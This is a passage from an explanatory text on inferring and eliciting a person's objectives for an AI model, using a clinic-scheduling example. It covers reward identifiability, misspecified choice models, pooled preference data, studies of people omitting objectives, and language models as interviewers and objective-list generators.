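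The objectives give different rankings when a new option appears, such as a timetable with a six-day wait, 50 per cent continuity and no overtime. Plan B still scores higher on the first two rows, but on the third row the new timetable scores −6 and Plan B scores −9.6. If the manager holds the first objective and the assistant acts on the third, she gets the new timetable, which scores −1 on her objective, instead of Plan B, which scores −0.2.

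*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general account of the problem. It treats a source of data as a function *f* that turns a reward function into evidence. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that evidence can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the reward function is only partially identifiable. Let *g* be whatever someone wants to work out from the reward function, such as which plan to adopt. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same *f* also have the same *g*. In the clinic, *f* maps her objective to her choice among the three plans. The ambiguity does no harm if she only ever has to choose among those plans, because B is best under every objective that fits the evidence, but it matters once new timetables are possible.

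The framework also implies that no analysis of the same data, however clever, can settle the question, because anything the assistant computes from her choices is at least as ambiguous as the choices themselves.

In tasks that unfold over many steps, some of the ambiguity remains even for someone who behaves perfectly. Its best-known form is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for each step:

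R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *s′* the next state, and γ the discount on future rewards. The function Φ gives each state a number. The agent gains the number of the state it enters and loses the number of the state it leaves. Suppose there is no discounting, and a reward function gives the manager five points whenever the waiting list becomes short and takes them away when it grows again or the year ends. Over the year these points cancel out, apart from an amount fixed by where she started, so she would run the clinic the same way with or without them. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best. Skalse and colleagues describe other changes that also leave the best behaviour the same, such as moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

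*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the behaviour of noisily rational agents also identifies the reward function only up to such a potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this happens because choice probabilities depend only on differences in value between the available actions. Raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount leaves these probabilities unchanged. Analysts can add a constraint that selects a single reward function, but the constraint is a convention and gives no evidence that the person holds that function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general spaces of states and actions, and shows that behaviour does not constrain the rewards for situations it never leads to. *Learning Rewards in Strategic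 Games* (2026) studies settings with more than one agent and aims only to recover a reward function that preserves how the agents respond to one another. Even this can be impossible when the data show only one fixed pair of strategies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work from 2021 showing that behaviour in several environments leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than behaviour in one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results, a learned reward function can transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. The assistant may therefore learn more from the manager's choices in a month when two doctors are on leave than from those in another ordinary month.

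Her mistakes can also help identify her weights. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, and over many months picks A, B and C 10, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, those frequencies determine the differences between her scores. Only one pair of weights then fits, 0.1 for continuity and 0.2 for overtime. But this depends on knowing β, which the frequencies alone can't determine. If β is 2, the same frequencies imply a weight of about 0.017 for continuity and 0.6 for overtime.

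### When nobody knows how the person errs

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this problem. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. An assistant sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If the manager always picks plan A, she may want short waits and be good at getting them. Alternatively, she may want long waits and always pick the plan that serves that goal worst, or she may want nothing in particular and pick A out of habit.

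More observation can't separate these explanations, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant can already predict her behaviour perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together, and show that absurd pairs do very well. A pair in which she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment takes only a few more instructions to describe than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also produces a pair about as simple as the original, so simplicity can't even establish whether she likes short waits or hates them.

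As part of their case, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of a person must be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each of her biases is. Their evidence includes the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and changes it more for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

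People nevertheless read each other's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that an assistant needs such assumptions too. This is a reason to doubt any claim that a system has learned someone's values from behaviour alone. It is a much weaker objection to an assistant that starts from assumptions the manager would accept, such as that she isn't trying to make her patients wait.

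### Features the model lacks

So far, the right objective has always been among the candidates. Suppose instead that the assistant's model has features for waiting and overtime but none for continuity. The manager chooses B over A and C because her patients want to see their own doctor. The assistant can still explain her choice perfectly by giving each overtime hour a penalty between 0.5 and 0.75. Each month she picks B again appears to confirm this explanation. When the timetable with no overtime and 50 per cent continuity becomes available, the assistant will recommend it with confidence.

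Mindermann and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in simulation. The true reward function depended on combinations of features, but in one condition the program assumed it was a simple weighted sum. The program became nearly certain of its answer and did badly in new environments. The same kind of question worked well when the candidates included functions with such combinations. A program can therefore become nearly certain of a wrong objective because the true one was never among its candidates.

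One response is to give the assistant richer data, as in the version of Lavaland where 50 raw measurements replaced named terrain types. Those measurements contained information about lava, although nobody had named it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that raw data don't always help. If the robot saw each terrain only as a colour, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would match what the designer wanted. Richer data also add weights to estimate, so the same few choices fit even more objectives.

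### A wrong model of how people judge

An assistant can have every relevant feature and still misread the manager if it is wrong about how she chooses. The noisy model treats each mistake as random and independent of the others. Suppose the software lists plan A first, and for three months she accepts it without looking at the other plans. Under the noisy model with β = 1, each of these choices is about nine times as likely if she cares only about waiting as if she has the fuller objective. Starting from even odds, the assistant ends up more than 99 per cent sure that she cares only about waiting.

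It can also be wrong about which options she had. Her choice of B is evidence against C only if C was open to her. If the doctors' contracts ruled C out, the upper limit on her weights disappears, and she might value continuity at 0.2 or more. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors are sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward function. They also review attempts to build more realistic models, which allow for people's tendency to discount the near future too steeply or to avoid risk. A 2021 empirical study by Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that improving the model reduces them. Skalse and Abate themselves work out, for each of the standard models, exactly how far real behaviour can depart from it before the inference fails. They think it will never be realistic to remove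 such errors entirely.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the reverse, changing how people answer so that their answers fit the model. Participants compared short clips of a van in a delivery game, where it loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The model most common in RLHF, partial return, assumes that people prefer the clip in which the van collects more points. The regret model assumes that they prefer the clip in which the van's decisions are closer to the best possible ones. The two models predict different choices when one clip shows the van taking a detour to pick up a coin and the other shows it heading straight for its destination but ends before it arrives.

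Because the researchers taught every participant the scoring rules, they knew the true reward function and could check how well each model predicted participants' answers. They tried showing people each clip's points or regret, training them to judge by one of these, and rewording the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the version meant to favour the regret model was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

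| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Answers the target model predicts, control | Answers the target model predicts, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the figure | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
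| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the figures had a large effect, but this requires already knowing the true reward function. Training also worked, except that people trained on regret did not apply the training to a new game, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed to fatigue. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was clear only for partial return. A further experiment used a game that involved chance, with 10 people per group. In it, a question designed to favour a third model moved people's answers towards the regret model instead.

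The control groups may be the most useful part of the study. In each of these four comparisons, the regret model fit the unsteered participants better than the more widely used partial return model did. The difference would matter more for an assistant that asks the manager to compare whole months of running a clinic than it does for most current language models, because the two preference models mostly coincide when people judge a single answer.

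When people's answers conformed more closely to the preference model, the learned reward functions were usually better, but not always. People trained on partial return followed it closely, yet their answers produced worse reward functions than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to non-identifiability, an ambiguity that remained even when people followed the model.

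Most of the groups were small. The statistical tests also compared individual answers, even though each person gave up to 50, which probably makes the effects look more certain than they are. Because the researchers supplied the aims, the study can't show whether such training changes people's own aims. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. If the manager learned to answer by a rule she only partly accepts, her answers would be more consistent but might be worse evidence of what she wants.

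### People with different aims in one dataset

Reward models usually learn from many people at once. Earlier studies cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people rating answers have wide discretion in interpreting instructions such as "helpful" and "harmless", and often disagree. More data would average out random error, but when people have different aims that the dataset doesn't record, it only gives a more precise estimate of a mixture of those aims.

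Suppose 100 clinic managers each compare every pair of plans once and make no mistakes. Sixty of them care only about waiting, so they rank the plans A, B, C. The other forty hold the fuller objective and rank them B, C, A. Plan A wins 60 comparisons against B and 60 against C, a total of 120. Plan B wins 40 against A and 100 against C, a total of 140. When every pair appears equally often, a reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry ranks the options by their total wins, so it puts B first, although 60 of the 100 managers prefer A. It also predicts that 58 per cent of managers would choose B over A, when only 40 per cent do.

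If the comparisons had left out plan C, the model would have put A first. The pooled ranking of A and B thus depends on how each compares with C, which no manager ranks first. Someone who saw only the small gap between the scores of A and B might think the managers were nearly indifferent, when in fact they are split and each has a definite favourite.

The same thing can happen with one person's answers. If the manager cares mostly about waiting during the winter flu season and mostly about continuity in summer, an assistant that pools a year of her choices may learn an objective that doesn't match her priorities in either season.

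Personalised reward models respond by giving each person some parameters of her own. Learning a separate model for everyone would take too many answers, so a common design learns a few shared reward functions from the whole group and a small set of mixing weights for each person:

Rᵢ(x) = aᵢ₁R₁(x) + aᵢ₂R₂(x) + … + aᵢₖRₖ(x)

The shared functions R₁ to Rₖ capture how people tend to differ, and the numbers aᵢ₁ to aᵢₖ give person *i*'s position on each. Other designs estimate a person's position from a few of her past comparisons, or predict a spread of scores for each outcome so that disagreement stays visible.

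In the simplest case, each manager belongs to one of the two groups above. The assistant starts by giving a new manager a 40 per cent chance of holding the fuller objective. If she says she prefers B to A, and the assistant allows for mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model does, that chance rises to about 83 per cent. One answer changes the estimate this much because the other managers' answers have already narrowed the possibilities to two.

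This narrowing is also the approach's main weakness. A manager who cares most about patients who can't travel may fit neither group, and the assistant will assign her to the closer one. Adding more shared functions lets the assistant represent unusual aims, but each one adds a number to estimate from her few answers. If there are too few, several mixtures will fit her answers equally well.

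## Asking questions to find what the person left out

An assistant can learn about aims missing from its model by asking the manager to name them. But the manager can name only those that come to mind, and experiments suggest that about half won't.

### How much people leave out

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies with business students. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then read a list of about 30 objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of these matched one they had written. Any ticked objective without a match was one they had omitted.

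In the first study, 62 full-time students imagined choosing a business school, a choice they had all recently made. In the second, 70 executive students did the same but ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of on their own. In the third, 28 students who were looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder after about three days and encouragement to consult other people.

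| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked | On their own list | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, people omitted "nearly half" of their objectives, but the averages come to slightly more than half. The omitted objectives were often important. Among the executive students, 35 per cent had not listed the objective they later ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated their objectives from 1 to 9, and gave the omitted ones 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

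Ticking items on a list is easy, so people may have ticked some they barely cared about. To check whether the ratings were meaningful, Bond and colleagues added an objective that no internship student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9. Participants were also generous when matching their own lists to the master list, which made their lists look more complete than they were. One participant counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making networking contacts.

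The master list may have created some of the objectives it seemed to recover, since people often form a preference in response to a question. The studies also didn't test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

Keeney had seen a similar gap in a company. In 1995 he began helping Seagate, a disk drive maker, set objectives for a software business it had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers, shareholders and their own careers, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 objectives, but the average executive had named only 14, with totals ranging from 8 to 23. The executives then agreed as a group that the combined list represented the business's objectives. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because an executive can go along with a colleague's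 objective without sharing it.

### Prompts that help people remember

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 94 students to list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them what they had missed and asked why. Of the 78 usable explanations, 49 per cent described thinking too narrowly and 36 per cent not thinking hard enough.

The data from the 2008 studies also supported this. Bond and colleagues divided each master list into four categories and counted how many objectives people had thought of in each. In one study, participants averaged 2.6 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest, where an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because the fullest category is by definition the one where a person happened to do best. But the clinic manager could plausibly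 show the same pattern. She might start with patients, list four objectives about them and never get to her staff.

To broaden people's thinking, the researchers gave 158 MBA students one of three versions of the task. One group got plain instructions, another got five headings such as "personal costs", and the third got four sample objectives to start them off. The headings made the lists more detailed, raising the average number of objectives from 9.2 to 12.7, but no more complete. When these students saw the master list, they found they had omitted an average of 7.9 relevant objectives, the same as the group with plain instructions. The group given sample objectives omitted more, an average of 10.8. Similarly, memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

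In a larger experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives each for choosing an internship, then received one of six requests to list more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at first and that most can find more with a little extra thought.

| Request | Objectives added | Share of people who added any |
|---|---|---|
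| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Most of the gain came from the warning, and asking for a larger number of objectives helped further. Headings added little once people had read the warning, and the difference between 2.77 and 3.56 could be due to chance. People rated the added objectives about as important as the ones they had written first.

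An assistant that ends an interview with "Is there anything else?" is therefore making nearly the least effective request in the table. Bond and colleagues recommend that a person first write a list alone and then try to roughly double it. Headings can come next, and a ready-made list of possible objectives should come last so that it doesn't narrow the person's thinking. If the manager's own list has three items, the assistant would tell her that it is probably missing another three and ask for them before suggesting any itself.

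### Choosing a question by expected information

Once the assistant knows which features matter, it still needs their weights. Each question takes some of the manager's time, so it should ask those whose answers will narrow the possibilities most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate objective *i*. The expected information from a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy after the answer.

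The manager's choice of plan B fitted three sets of weights: a balanced set (0.1 per point of continuity, minus 0.2 per overtime hour), a continuity set (0.07 per point, nothing for overtime) and an overtime set (minus 0.6 per hour, nothing for continuity). If the three sets are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

Suppose the manager makes no mistakes. Asking whether she prefers A or B gives 0 bits, because she would answer B under all three sets. The assistant could instead invent a plan D, with a six-day wait, 60 per cent continuity and no overtime, and ask whether she prefers B or D. D scores higher than B under the balanced set (0 to −0.2) and the overtime set (−6 to −9.6), while B scores higher under the continuity set (−1.1 to −1.8). If she answers B, only the continuity set is left and the entropy falls to zero. If she answers D, two sets are left and the entropy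 is 1 bit. She is twice as likely to answer D as B, so the average entropy after her answer is 0.667 bits, and the question gives 1.585 − 0.667, or about 0.92 bits.

Real answers give less information because people make errors. If the manager errs as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, "B or D?" gives about 0.26 bits. Much of the loss comes from the balanced set, under which the two plans are so close that her answer is nearly random. "A or B?" now gives about 0.07 bits, because she would choose B more reliably under some sets than under others.

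Bits also don't measure how much the answer will improve the decision. Suppose the clinic could adopt plan D. Before asking anything, the assistant should recommend D, which has the best average score over the three sets. The last column of the table shows how much each question would raise the expected score of the plan she ends up with, again assuming she makes no mistakes.

| Question | Balanced | Continuity | Overtime | Expected information | Expected gain, in days of waiting |
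|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | B | B | B | 0 bits | 0 |
| B or D? | D | B | D | 0.92 bits | 0.23 |
| A or C? | C | A | A | 0.92 bits | 0 |

"A or C?" is as informative as "B or D?", but the assistant would recommend D however she answered "A or C?". Her answer to "B or D?" could change the recommendation. There is a one in three chance that she would choose B, and she would then get a plan that is 0.7 better for her than D. When her time is short, expected gain is a better guide than informativeness for choosing questions.

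Both measures cover only the candidate objectives. If none of these objectives includes a feature for patients who can't travel, they all predict the same answer to any question about such patients, so the question scores 0 bits and the assistant never asks it. Expected information can therefore help the assistant determine the weights of features it already has, but not find the features that people omit.

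### Language models as interviewers

A language model can ask about things that nobody has listed as candidates. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model's prompt contains a description of the task, the conversation so far, and an instruction to write the most informative next question. The model has no explicit set of hypotheses and doesn't calculate entropy, so its choice of question depends on what it learned in training about people and the subject.

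The researchers tried three kinds of question. Open questions invite a free answer, as when an assistant asks the manager what patients complain about. Yes/no questions, such as whether she would accept longer waits so that patients could see their own doctor, are quicker to answer. Generated edge cases are invented examples for her to judge, such as a timetable that cuts the wait to three days by closing the evening clinic. An edge case can bring up a feature she would never have listed, but only if the model includes it.

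Li and colleagues tested GATE on 388 people in three tasks:

- Article recommendation: predicting which of 16 online articles a person would want to read.
- Moral reasoning: predicting in which of 28 situations the person would consider it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- Email validation: predicting which of 54 strings the person would accept as a well-formed email address.

Each participant did one task with one method for up to five minutes. Some answered the model's questions, while others wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. In the article task, further groups labelled real articles instead. All participants then judged the test cases, and GPT-4 used what they had written to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each one. A method scored well if it greatly raised the probability GPT-4 gave to their actual answers, and did so early in the five minutes.

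Open questions did significantly better than user-written paragraphs for articles and email addresses, and about equally well for moral reasoning. People found answering the model's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. The advantage was less certain when Li and colleagues compared only the results at the end of the five minutes, which suggests the questions mainly produced useful information sooner.

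Like Bond's students, the people who wrote paragraphs left out preferences without realizing it. In the article task, they rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant in the email task wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In that task, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than GPT-4's predictions with no information about the person, though the difference may be noise.

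These results are limited evidence about objectives. The email task measured what people believe about the format of an address, which is closer to knowledge than to preference. No participant in any of the tasks had to approve a rule or live with its results.

The questions also came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, several generations behind current models. A newer model may not be better at every part of the job. When the researchers gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, open questions still worked best for articles, but the email results were weaker because GPT-4o relied more on answers people had given by mistake.

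The interviewer can also narrow the conversation too soon. Mixtral, an openly available model, learned in its first exchange with one participant that they liked post-apocalyptic fiction. It then asked about emergency shelters, food storage and water purification, and was still on the theme more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked how running might build resilience in an emergency. Similarly, if a clinic manager mentioned overtime first, the interviewer could spend most of the interview on it.

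### Questioners tested on simulated people

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, much of the later work replaces the person with another language model. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which GPT-4o plays a user who has hidden preferences and answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. In the question-answering task, the user has one to three hidden preferences, and the model under test can ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each turn, the model under test writes a full answer to the user's original request. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether that answer satisfies every hidden preference, and the conversation ends as soon as an answer does.

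The benchmark also includes the guessing game 20 Questions and a task in which the model summarises a text to suit the user. Tsaknakis and colleagues report overall success rates of 32 to 98 per cent, depending on the task, the topic and the number of things to discover. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on medical care but only 20 to 50 per cent on shopping, where the lowest rate is below the reported overall range.

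In one example, the simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisines, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, so it found the preference on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B followed up on the user's interest in Indian food with questions about regions, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

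In an analysis of errors in the question-answering task, the most common mistakes came after the assistant had discovered a preference. It later neglected or contradicted the preference, or applied it only partly in its final answer. At the clinic, an assistant making this kind of mistake would learn that continuity matters to the manager and then propose plan A anyway.

The summarising task was much easier when users volunteered information. In this version, the simulated user saw a draft summary at every turn and could either answer the model's question or comment on the draft. Tsaknakis and colleagues tested two models on three kinds of text, and the success rate rose in every case. The smallest gain was from 67 to 80 per cent, for Claude 3.5 Haiku on Wikipedia articles, and the largest was from 64 to 100 per cent, for GPT-4o-mini on patents. Because the user could both see the drafts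 and volunteer information, we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

The models in the benchmark asked questions without special training for it. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model for the purpose, using a method inspired by the diffusion models that generate images. An image model of this kind learns to undo noise that its developers have added to a picture step by step. Here the picture is a written profile of someone's taste in films, and the noise is the removal of information:

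1. A language model sorts the profile from general facts, such as favourite genres, to specific ones, such as favourite directors.
2. It writes a question that each fact would answer.
3. The program deletes the facts one by one, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty.
4. At each stage, a second model learns to produce the question that would restore the last fact deleted.

A film fan's profile might say that he likes action films, admires Steven Spielberg and has little interest in animated musicals. The program first deletes the fact about musicals and pairs the remaining profile with the question "Do you have any interest in animated musical dramas?" It then deletes the fact about Spielberg, and so on. The trained model works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty profile and asking about genres before details.

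Montazeralghaem and colleagues report that this training helped Gemma, a small open model, reconstruct more of a simulated user's profile. Gemma also learned to begin with general questions, as GPT-4o-mini had done with the Mumbai restaurants. But the researchers built that order into the training examples, so Gemma's use of it isn't independent evidence that it is the best order.

Both projects used only simulated users whose preferences stayed fixed. GPT-4o had the preference about spicy food written in its instructions, so it could report it as soon as someone asked about diet, which a person who has forgotten an objective can't do. The simulated film fans replied "I don't know" to any question their profile didn't cover, so a question that led someone to notice a new aim would have looked like a wasted turn. The judge also ended each benchmark conversation at the first satisfactory answer,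 whereas a real assistant has to decide for itself whether it has asked enough.

Li and colleagues tested how well simulated people could stand in for real ones by having GPT-4 answer as a range of invented characters. Methods that did better with the characters generally also did better with real people on the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not on moral reasoning. A high score with simulated users is therefore decent evidence that an assistant can retrieve preferences people could already put into words. It is much weaker evidence that the assistant can find the half of their objectives that people don't think of, or the weights that a manager works out only by comparing plans.

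### AI suggestions compared with professional analysts

The master lists in Bond's studies helped people recognise many objectives they had missed, but few decisions come with a master list. A language model can write such a list in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert examined how good these lists are for decisions by organisations and public bodies. They took six published studies in which professional decision analysts had worked out objectives for problems such as evacuating large buildings, military energy supply and automated driving.

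For each subject, Simon and Siebert gave GPT-4o Mini a one-sentence request and a longer one that explained what makes a good set of objectives. They scored the 12 sets from 1 to 7 on nine criteria, and at least one author of each original study then reviewed the scores. Simon and Siebert also tried two ways of improving the sets for cybersecurity and drug development. The table's two right-hand columns give the scores for the longer request alone and then with both improvements.

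| Criterion | What it requires | Median of 12 sets | Cybersecurity | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Every objective is needed to choose the best option | 3 | 2.5 → 5.5 | 4 → 5.5 |
| Controllable | The choice can affect each objective | 5 | 4.5 → 5.5 | 5.5 → 6 |
| Complete | Nothing that could affect the choice is missing | 2.75 | 3 → 4 | 5 → 4.5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
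| Operational | The necessary data are obtainable | 5 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| Decomposable | Each objective can be judged separately | 2.75 | 1.5 → 4.5 | 3 → 4.5 |
| Non-redundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 | 2 → 5 | 2.5 → 5 |
| Concise | Similar objectives are grouped | 2 | 2 → 4.5 | 2 → 5 |
| Understandable | The wording is clear to everyone affected | 6.25 | 5 → 6.5 | 6.5 → 6 |

Most of the objectives were sensible individually but worked badly together, mainly because the model mixed means objectives with fundamental ones. A fundamental objective matters in itself for the decision, while a means objective matters only because it helps achieve something else. For automated driving, the model's objectives included minimising response time, which matters because slow responses cause accidents. If safety is already on the list, adding response time counts part of safety twice.

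Double counting can change which plan scores highest. Suppose an assistant adds "shorten the queue" to the manager's fuller objective as a separate feature. If the queue's length rises in step with the wait, each day of waiting might now subtract 2 points instead of 1. Plan A would then score −6, plan B −6.2 and plan C −9.9. The scheduler would go back to choosing plan A, even though the manager cares about every item on the list.

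The sets usually contained 20 objectives, but they also had gaps. For building evacuation, both sets left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. For automated driving, both left out speed and comfort. The sets for military energy were the most complete, perhaps because the analysts had drawn their objectives from public documents that the model may also have seen. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the evacuation study, reviewed both AI-generated sets for it and commented, "Both lists are better than most individuals could create." He added that neither was fit for a high-quality decision analysis.

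Explaining the criteria in the request barely helped. It raised only 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six. The model mostly failed to follow an explicit instruction to leave out means objectives.

Simon and Siebert had more success with two other techniques. The first was a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which guides a model through intermediate steps. They gave the model a series of ways to think of objectives, such as making a wish list for an ideal option. The second was to criticise the model's first set and ask for a revision, without giving the correct answer. Each technique helped a little, and together they cut each set to six objectives. As the table shows, this removed much of the repetition but did little for completeness, which fell slightly for drug development. The second technique also requires a critic who can recognise a means objective, which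 most clinic managers aren't trained to do.

The two people who scored the sets knew which ones came from an AI system, and each had co-authored one of the six benchmark studies. They didn't score the professional analysts' sets on the same scale, so the study shows how far the AI-generated sets fell short of an ideal, not how much better the analysts would have scored. All the scored sets came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Simon and Siebert ran some of the requests on larger models available in 2025, and the main results broadly held, though Gemini 2.5 Pro gave shorter lists.

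They propose dividing the work according to these strengths:

1. The people making the decision list their own objectives, and separately an AI system produces another list from a detailed request.
2. People merge the lists, keeping an objective that appears on only one of them if it is essential and not redundant.
3. The AI system improves the wording so that each objective is clear and measurable. People then group similar objectives and remove those that overlap.
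4. The decision-makers check that the final set captures what matters, and return to an earlier step if it doesn't.

People list their own objectives first so that the AI system's suggestions don't anchor them. Bond's experiment supports this precaution, since seeing just four sample objectives made people overlook more of their own.

Simon and Siebert demonstrate the procedure on military energy, starting with nine human objectives and twelve from an AI system. Merging the lists leaves nine objectives, and the human revision cuts these to six. For instance, it removes operational readiness because that objective matters as a means to mission capability, which is also on the list. But Simon and Siebert invented the human list for the demonstration, and they don't test whether the procedure produces better objectives than analysts would produce alone.

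The clinic manager might list waiting time, then add continuity and overtime after a warning that her list is probably incomplete. The assistant's separate list might include missed appointments, staff turnover and access for patients who can't travel. She could drop missed appointments if they matter to her only because they lengthen the wait. Access for patients who can't travel might be an aim she had forgotten, or one she accepts because it sounds like something a good manager would want. The assistant could check by asking how many extra days of waiting she would accept to improve that access. If she wouldn't accept any, it doesn't belong in the objective.

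## Writing the objective so that the person can check and edit it

Once the clinic manager has decided that waiting, continuity and overtime all matter, the assistant has to record them in a form that a scheduler can follow and she can correct. These requirements conflict because a scheduler needs an exact score for every timetable, while most people find mistakes more easily in a sentence than in a formula.

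### Four ways to write an objective

| Form | What the person can check | What a machine can do with it | What tends to get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical weights | Whether each trade-off is acceptable, if she knows the units | Score and rank any number of options | Absolute limits, and the reasons for each weight |
| Program code | The results for cases she tries, and the logic if she reads code | Score options exactly, including limits and exceptions | The reasons, and any case the programmer didn't foresee |
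| Rules or criteria in plain language | Whether each sentence describes what she wants | Apply them case by case with a language model, or convert them to numbers | How much of one aim is worth giving up for another |
| Linked goals | Why each aim is there and which steps serve it | Find relevant background, but not rank options without added weights or rules | How much each goal counts |

Weights are easy to misread. In the manager's fuller objective, a day of waiting counts ten times as much as a percentage point of continuity, so waiting seems far more important. But across plans A, B and C, the wait varies by five days, worth 5 points, and continuity varies by 45 percentage points, worth 4.5 points. It would be just as accurate to tell her that the two matter about equally in choosing among these plans.

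Some programs rescale each feature so that its lowest value among the options is 0 and its highest is 1, which means a weight applies to the whole range. If someone added a timetable with a 20-day wait, the same weight of 5 on waiting would subtract about 0.3 points per day instead of 1.

Code can specify details that a short formula leaves open, such as whether "wait" means the average or the longest wait. Several research systems already use a language model to write reward functions as code. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) note in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* that such a program takes less computation to run than a language model that judges every case, but is less flexible. Most managers could check the program only by trying it on examples.

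### The clinic's objective as a formula and as a rule

Suppose the assistant writes the manager's objective in two ways:

- Formula: score = −1 × days' wait + 0.1 × continuity − 0.2 × overtime hours
- Rule: "Let as many patients as possible see their own doctor, but don't add more than four days to the wait. If two timetables tie, choose the one with less overtime."

The rule is easier to read, but it doesn't specify where the four days start. If the assistant counts from the shortest available wait, plan A's four days, the limit is eight days and it picks plan B. If it counts from the clinic's current wait, say six days, the limit is ten days and it picks plan C. The formula avoids this ambiguity because each extra day subtracts one point wherever the count starts.

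However, the formula would give a timetable with a ten-day wait, 100 per cent continuity and no overtime a score of 0, ahead of plan B at −0.2. If the manager would never accept a ten-day wait, the formula is wrong, but she could easily miss the error when reading its three weights.

### From a screenshot to an editable objective

*Just-In-Time Objectives* describes a way to draft an objective before the user has written anything. The researchers built it into Poppins, a browser extension that works as follows:

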